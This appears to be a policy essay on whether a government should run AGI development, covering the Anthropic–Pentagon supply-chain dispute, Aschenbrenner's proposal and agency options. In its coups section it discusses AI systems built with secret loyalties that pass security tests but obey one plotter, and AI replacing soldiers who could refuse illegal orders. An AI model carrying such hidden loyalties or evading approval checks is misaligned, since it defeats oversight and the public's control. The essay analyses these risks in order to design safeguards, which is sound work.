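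Anthropic refused. On February 27 President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. The formal designation in March was narrower. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) read it as covering only customers' use of Claude as a direct part of their contracts with the department.

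The government's case rested mainly on a four-page memo by Emil Michael, an under secretary. Michael wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation. He also objected that the company wanted "an approval role in the operational decision chain". He later explained that Anthropic's leaders had said at a December 2025 meeting that officials would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its limits. An Anthropic executive had also questioned a contractor about Claude's use in an operation abroad, which press reports identified as the January raid to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Before the designation, Amodei told the department that Anthropic did not object to that use.

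The broader principle has defenders outside the government. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may criticize the government and decline its business. But he argues that it can't become part of military systems and keep "a private veto over lawful operations", because people who answer to the public should set the terms of war.

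Two federal courts then reached opposite results. On August 27 the California court set aside the designation Hegseth had made under a 2010 law, which covers the risk that "an adversary" will sabotage a system. The judge found that Anthropic could not access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had deployed it, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other opaque AI model. The judge also noted that on March 4, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael had emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. She concluded that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, though the Pentagon remained free to buy from someone else.

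On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a second designation, under a 2018 law that covers manipulation of a product by "any person". In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the majority reasoned that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, that these had more than once stopped it from doing tasks for government users, and that the dispute over the foreign operation had left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would perform. The majority held that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). It also reasoned that, although Anthropic couldn't access a deployed model, the Pentagon would need new versions, which Anthropic would also train.

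Judge Karen Henderson dissented, reading the law as aimed at deception and subversion, not at a contractor that openly enforces its limits. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would face the same choice between obeying the Secretary and being labeled a national security threat. Both rulings can stand for now because the designations rest on different laws. But the courts also disagree about the government's motive. The appeals judges thought the Pentagon had acted because of a contract term, not Anthropic's opinions.

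Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case. Anthropic warned in its petition that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Leon Panetta, a former CIA director and defense secretary, was among those who backed the request, Law360 reported in *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*. The petition was still pending in mid-November. On November 20, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably grant the petition.

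The dispute gives Aschenbrenner some support, because a private company tried to limit lawful uses of a technology that the military had come to rely on. Hegseth could dismiss this in February because he had other suppliers. If one lab had the only superintelligence, as in Cotra's scenario, the same two exceptions would give it a real veto over national policy.

But the power to refuse to supply a weapon is much smaller than the power to command one. Anthropic couldn't order a strike or see what the Pentagon typed into Claude. The government kept control of its operations by dropping a supplier, an ordinary purchasing decision that didn't require it to run a lab. Thayer's principle likewise concerns how the military uses AI, not who decides what researchers build.

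The harder disagreement is over the word "lawful". If surveillance law is out of date, Congress should change it. A clause in one company's contract is a poor substitute because it doesn't bind its competitors, but until Congress acts, the clause is one of the few limits there is. A defense-led project would remove the clause without changing the law, and would also remove the outside company that could object. Anthropic could argue its case in public and ask a judge to rule on it, whereas a researcher with the same objection inside a classified project would have far fewer ways to raise it.

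### When soldiers can't refuse

One of the checks Aschenbrenner trusts is that generals will refuse illegal orders, but this works only while the orders go to people. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a report for the research group Forethought, examines what happens when AI receives them instead. Even a dictator needs soldiers to use force and civil servants to run the government, and those people can refuse. Leaders who could replace them with obedient AI would no longer need anyone's support.

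*AI-Enabled Coups* describes two further dangers. The head of an AI project could build systems with secret loyalties, such as military robots that pass security tests but answer to one person. A few senior officials could also keep the most capable AI for themselves and use it to plan strategy, develop weapons and attack computer networks until they were strong enough to take over. Davidson and colleagues think the most likely plotters are leaders of frontier AI projects, heads of state and military officials, so the danger exists in both companies and governments.

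Aschenbrenner writes in a footnote that a lab's chief executive who wanted to overthrow the government wouldn't need employees' cooperation, because AI would have replaced most of them. The same reasoning applies to a president whose forces consist mostly of drones, but Aschenbrenner uses it only against companies. The constitutional checks he relies on have a record of more than two hundred years, but only with human soldiers.

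His plan to merge the labs could make matters worse, because it would leave a single provider with exclusive access to the best systems. Davidson and colleagues recommend that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers, and that developers share their best systems with multiple parties so that no one has exclusive access.

Nuclear weapons are not a reassuring model either. Gibbons points out that the president can order a nuclear strike without anyone else's agreement. Harris and Harris, who take the idea of a national project seriously, worry about how much power it could give to a single appointee. Voters don't elect that appointee and can't vote them out, as they can a president.

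### Checks on a government project

Aschenbrenner briefly suggests several safeguards, including a role for Congress and Senate confirmation of key officials. These would constrain who runs the project and how much it can spend, but they are weaker against misuse by someone already in charge. The Senate votes on an official once, before it knows what orders that person will give, and Congress can cut off money only for activities it knows about.

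He also wants allies involved, including Britain, Japan, South Korea and the NATO countries, partly because they would provide "helpful checks and balances". His precedent is the Quebec Agreement, in which Churchill and Roosevelt pooled their work on the bomb and promised not to use it against others without each other's consent. An American president would find it hard to bypass a foreign government that had a share of the computing power and a right of consent. But the Quebec Agreement was secret, so it bound the two leaders without giving either country's legislature a say. Allies are also likely to care more about how Washington uses superintelligence abroad than about how it treats Americans.

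Requiring several sign-offs would address the danger of a single commander more directly. Suppose the government took over Tamarack and required three approvals before anyone could retrain its best model or give it a new military task. The approvals might come from the project's director, an inspector who reports to Congress, and a judge, so a plotter would need all three. But collecting them may take too long, since Aschenbrenner wants a command structure because he expects an intelligence explosion to demand hard decisions within days. The rule could exempt urgent defensive measures, but a plotter would then have a strong reason to call an order urgent. Sign-offs also help only if the software enforces them, since a model secretly loyal to the plotter could carry out orders without them.

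Cotra's second remedy is therefore as relevant to a government project as to a company. A model trained to obey the law rather than whoever gives it orders could take over the general's role of refusing illegal orders. Someone would have to decide in advance how the model should handle unclear cases, and auditors would have to confirm that nobody had changed its training.

The September ruling complicates this because, if a supplier's motive doesn't matter, a lab that trained its model to refuse orders it considered unlawful, against the Pentagon's wishes, might qualify as a supply chain risk. Congress could avoid the problem by requiring such training in every model the military uses. Aschenbrenner doesn't discuss such a rule. He writes that "scarcely any attention" has gone into how the checks and balances would work or what a sane chain of command would look like. This is a large gap in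 his argument that the government already has such a chain of command.

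## Which agency would lead, and what the government has done so far

Aschenbrenner also doesn't trust regulators or competing startups to manage an intelligence explosion. In *The Project*, he predicts that it will bring "an insane year" in which the situation shifts every week and somebody has to make life-or-death decisions from ambiguous data. He thinks regulators would be too slow, because they would spend years on careful evaluations and then push standards through a bureaucracy. Even a startup that wanted to give up some of its lead for safety would need its competitors to do the same, and he expects at least some of them to refuse.

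He thinks a government project might handle the crisis badly, but that startups would probably handle it worse. He expects officials to be "incredibly late and hamfisted", as they were with the atomic bomb. Szilard believed their slowness had delayed the bomb by at least a year.

### Whether to delay a training run

In his example, tests of whether an AI system does what its makers want have become ambiguous, and there are signs that the next generation might go wrong. The decision is whether to wait three months, which would give the researchers more confidence. Then intelligence reports arrive that China has stolen the weights and is racing ahead with its own intelligence explosion.

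Suppose Tamarack, the imaginary lab, is in this position, and its researchers think they have a 10 percent chance of losing control of the next model if they train it now and a 4 percent chance if they wait. Waiting lowers that risk by 6 percentage points. If losing control and losing to China would be equally bad, Tamarack should wait unless the delay adds more than 6 points to the chance that China wins. If losing to China would be only half as bad, it should wait unless the delay adds more than 12 points.

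The theft makes this harder to work out. If China is building on the stolen model, its version has the same warning signs, and an accident in a Chinese data center could be as dangerous as one in the United States. An American delay wouldn't reduce that danger unless the researchers found the fault and somebody told Beijing. The intelligence could also be wrong, in which case the United States would lose very little by waiting.

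Tamarack can estimate the accident risk but not how the delay would affect the race. It doesn't see intelligence reports, can't make its competitors wait, and has no authority to negotiate with China or disrupt a Chinese data center. Aschenbrenner is right that a company is badly placed to make this decision alone.

But a regulator with security clearances could supply most of what is missing. If Congress had given it emergency powers, it could read the reports and, within hours, order every American lab to wait. It couldn't order Tamarack to go ahead, but labs in a race seldom need such an order. It could also require three months of safety research before approving the next run. The example is a good argument for giving someone in government fast, well-informed authority over training runs, which is a smaller role than running the lab. It is also a reason for caution about giving that authority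 to an intelligence agency, which would be judging the reliability of its own reports.

In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) draws on interviews with experts in AI safety and governance to ask how such a project could be made less dangerous. She takes no position on whether the government should centralize AGI development. Her first priority is for the project to keep assessing whether it can find a way to control systems smarter than people. She also wants its leaders to stay willing to abandon the race if it can't, and to plan from the start what they would do with AGI, including how to use their advantage without violence and preserve rivals' sovereignty.

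Several of her seven safety features apply directly to the three-month decision. Leaders would set risk thresholds in advance, and either they or the technical staff could trigger a pause. The project would have to make a positive case that each new stage was safe. A risk team, separate from the people managing the risks, would estimate the chance of catastrophe, while a geopolitics division would track rivals and plan for emergencies such as the theft of the model's weights. A board of technical experts with legal authority from Congress would make the final decision on training a new model. The other features include specialized internal audits, limits on what automated researchers may do, and work on technology for verifying international agreements.

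She also wants bad news to reach the top quickly. Her precedent is CRITIC, a system for urgent intelligence that dates from 1959. In its first year, it cut the time critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one hour. Under her proposal, researchers who disagreed with their managers would have a protected dissent channel, with a surrogate to argue their case anonymously.

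Thresholds set in advance would probably help, because leaders under pressure would find it harder to explain away a bad result. The board would be harder to make work. If it can block a training run, the project loses the simple chain of command that Aschenbrenner wants, and a president who believes the country is at war may not accept a veto by experts. But none of these features requires the Pentagon or an intelligence agency to be in charge.

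### The Pentagon, the intelligence agencies or Energy

The Pentagon's main qualification is that it would use the results. It also manages very large contracts with private companies and has the clear chain of command that Aschenbrenner values. But its job is to win wars, so its leaders would tend to give a report of Chinese progress more weight than an ambiguous safety test. The intelligence agencies know more about foreign attackers and foreign AI programs. But they work in secret, and Congress oversees them mainly through two committees that often meet in private, so outsiders would have the least chance of noticing misuse.

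Harris and Harris asked officials from dozens of departments and agencies who would lead a national project. They concluded that if a single department oversaw it, that would probably have to be the Department of Energy, with support from DARPA, the military's Cyber Command, the NSA and the CIA. The department has limited experience with the kind of supercomputers that train modern AI, but it has long run other supercomputers. It also has expertise in infrastructure, security, nonproliferation and power supply, and can sustain larger projects than DARPA can. They suggest, as one option, that the department sponsor a consortium of federally funded research centers to oversee the work.

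This is awkward for the case for defense or intelligence leadership, because Harris and Harris share most of its premises. They think superintelligence will effectively be a weapon, and they want the project to include offensive operations against China. Yet they give the Pentagon's agencies and the CIA only supporting roles.

The history of the bomb is also an argument for choosing the Energy Department. The Army built the bomb, but in 1946 Congress transferred the program to a civilian commission, whose weapons laboratories the Energy Department later inherited. Today those laboratories design American nuclear warheads, and the armed forces operate the missiles and aircraft that would carry them. If the country can divide the work this way for nuclear weapons, the Pentagon doesn't have to lead the development of superintelligence just because it is militarily important.

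Most of the energy, defense and national security specialists whom Harris and Harris consulted, including some in government, doubted that the department could run the work day to day. AI research moves fast and unpredictably, and leaders have to commit money and talented people quickly, which the government isn't equipped to do. Harris and Harris would therefore limit the department to high-level supervision and to close monitoring of security, control of the AI, and the integrity of the chain of command. They also want officials to speak directly to technical researchers, because they repeatedly heard that some labs filter what they tell the government. The labs would still do most of the building, in a public-private partnership.

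Their funding plan would also leave much of the project in private hands. They write that the largest cloud companies were expected to spend $300 billion on infrastructure in 2025, equal to nearly 20 percent of the federal discretionary budget, and that a secure project would cost significantly more. Private investors would therefore keep paying to improve capability, in return for profits from any model the project could safely sell. The government would pay for security, control and oversight, which investors have little reason to fund. Congress would provide "no-year" money, which stays available after the fiscal year ends.

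Both parts of this plan have drawbacks. Investors who earn money only when the project sells a model will press it to approve sales, which brings back some of the commercial pressure Aschenbrenner wants to escape. No-year funding would protect the project from budget standoffs, but Harris and Harris acknowledge that Congress gives up some of its power by granting it. That would weaken one of the few checks on leaders who might misuse the project.

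### What pooling the labs' resources would gain

A merged project would have more chips than any single lab. Berg and Ho (2025) estimated how much this would matter in *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?*, for the research group Epoch AI. They assumed that the government starts a project and pools the private sector's computing power, and that total investment reaches a share of national income similar to that of the Manhattan Project or the Apollo program at its peak.

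At Apollo's peak share, this would be about $244 billion a year. Three years of such spending would buy enough chips for a 100-day training run of about 1.2 × 10<sup>29</sup> operations, or basic arithmetic steps. A second estimate, based on projected sales by the chipmaker Nvidia, was about 3 × 10<sup>29</sup>. Berg and Ho concluded that a run of 2 × 10<sup>29</sup> operations would be possible by the end of 2027, about two years ahead of the trend. That is roughly 10,000 times what GPT-4 needed. The chips would need 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City uses on average, but Berg and Ho thought the government could find the power by giving the project priority.

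About half of the gain comes from pooling alone. The Apollo-sized budget wouldn't add much, since it is in line with what companies were already on course to spend on AI hardware. Pooling would give the largest project four or five times as much computing power, which would bring scaling forward by about a year. Berg and Ho weren't predicting a project, and they warn that a war over Taiwan could interrupt chip supplies and that preparatory experiments take time. Since no project had begun by December 2026, the end of 2027 now looks much too early even on their assumptions.

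Chips are only one source of progress. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for the same performance about every eight months until 2023. If that rate has continued, four or five times as many chips would equal about a year and a half of algorithmic progress, and a merger that delayed research by that long would cancel the gain from the extra chips.

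This weakens the case for merging the labs to train one giant model, but a merged project could also use the pooled chips to run more experiments on new ideas. It could combine the algorithmic secrets that the labs now keep from one another, a gain that Berg and Ho didn't count. However, separate labs try different ideas at the same time, and a single project might settle on one approach too early. If algorithms matter more than chips, losing good researchers over security clearances or a move to the desert would also do more harm.

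Better algorithms also complicate oversight. President Biden's 2023 executive order, since revoked, made companies report models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. As algorithms improve, increasingly capable models can fall below a fixed threshold like this. Hastings-Woodhouse favors requiring a report whenever "effective compute" grows by a set amount. This measure counts better algorithms as well as more chips, but is harder for outsiders to check.

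### Has the forecast started to come true?

Aschenbrenner predicted that by 2027 or 2028 the labs would merge, their core researchers would move to a secure site, and Congress would appropriate trillions of dollars. None of this had happened by early December 2026, but the government has become much more involved in AI, mostly within the past year.

| Step | Who acted | What it required of AI companies |
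|---|---|---|
| Genesis Mission, November 2025 | White House, through the Energy Department | Nothing, though they could join as partners |
| AI strategy, January 2026 | Pentagon | Contract terms for companies that sell to it |
| Order on early access to models, June 2, 2026 | White House | Nothing, because access is voluntary |
| Export controls, June 12, 2026 | Commerce Department | Anthropic had to withdraw two models until July 1 |
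| Memorandum on national security AI, June 2026 | White House, with tasks for several agencies | Contract terms for companies that sell to them |
| Accord with six companies, September 29, 2026 | White House | Promises with no legal force |

The Genesis Mission sounds most like The Project. Trump called for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project" in the order that created it (reproduced in Ballotpedia, *Launching the Genesis Mission*, 2025). But its purpose is to speed up science with AI, and it is much smaller than a frontier lab's program. The first year produced 297 projects (Department of Energy, *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence*, 2026), and the latest large awards came to $159 million (Graham, *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives*, 2026).

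Companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are contributing $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits to the Genesis Mission, according to *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* (Wilkinson, 2026). That is less than 1 percent of the infrastructure spending that Harris and Harris cite for 2025. Darío Gil, who runs the mission, has disputed reports that his office is diverting research funds to it, according to *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026).

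The Pentagon has mostly acted as a customer. Hegseth's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (January 2026) set a goal of deploying the latest models within 30 days of public release. In May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight AI companies to use their systems on classified networks, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026).

Trump extended this approach in June with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). He told the national security agencies to adapt commercial or open-source AI, and allowed them to develop their own where a commercial product wouldn't meet their security or mission needs. He also told the Pentagon, the Energy Department, the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA to form partnerships with "willing private-sector companies", which could include help with vetting staff, intelligence about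 threats, and better protection for data centers. Aschenbrenner thought the labs would need a government project to get this kind of help, but the agencies are to offer it without one. The memorandum also calls for a plan for high-security computing facilities. These are meant to give the agencies computing power for now, though they could one day house a government project.

The Commerce Department, a civilian agency, took the firmest action. According to Lawfare's summary, the stated aims of the June 2 order were to harden computer systems and protect American AI from theft. The order also proposed a voluntary framework for giving the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. Ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, and OpenAI later limited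 the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An October article in Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, called the result a licensing system in practice.

This is strict government supervision, since Commerce stopped a company from offering finished models but didn't take over its research. Officials used existing powers to stop a leading lab abruptly, which counts against Aschenbrenner's picture of regulators who need years to act. The episode doesn't show that they would make good decisions that quickly during an intelligence explosion.

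The September accord is much weaker. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that it is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. Basu (2026) summed up its terms in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Aschenbrenner had expected Washington to become somber and frightened around this time.

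Intelligence and defense officials lead the follow-up. In October Trump put Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, in charge of a task force called the Super Intelligence Force ("super intelligence" is Trump's name for AI in general). According to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), the group reports to Trump and his chief of staff, and its other leaders are Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission; and the head of the federal personnel office. Michael is to build the system labs will use to report hacks and other problems (Stan, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, 2026). The task force's charter, adopted on October 15, gives it until mid-February 2027 to settle how the government should handle AI. The task force did not discuss new laws or rules at its first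 meeting.

In early December the six companies agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, and to have minimum standards for technical controls in place a month later. These pledges are still voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). An intelligence official chairs the main federal body on AI, but he has no final say over what the labs develop.

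In June, Trump spoke favorably of partial government ownership of AI companies. *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compared his position to that of Senator Bernie Sanders. A minority stake would give taxpayers a share of the profits but would not necessarily give any agency control of the companies.

Aschenbrenner predicted that the national security state would be heavily involved in AGI, which already looks close to right. He also predicted, more specifically, that the labs would merge and work at a secure site by 2028, but so far the government has mostly moved toward supervising labs and buying from them.

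One explanation is that his premises also apply to industries that no government crash program took over. Electricity, for example, was powerful, spread quickly and became essential to every tank and missile factory. The same is true of steel, computing and the internet. The R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) makes a related complaint, that every major technological revolution brings calls for central control in the name of safety or security. Armed forces usually buy such technologies on the open market and keep only the last few steps secret, such as the design of a particular bomber.

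Whether this applies to AGI depends on how much work remains after a lab trains the model. If the armed forces must still combine it with secret data, special software and weapons, they can protect those parts and buy the model as they buy electricity, which is roughly the approach in the June memorandum. But if anyone with the weights could use the model to plan a cyberattack or design a weapon, the comparison with electricity would fail because the weights themselves would need protection. The government would then have a strong reason to control access to the model, as Commerce did in June, though it could do that without choosing which model the lab trained next.
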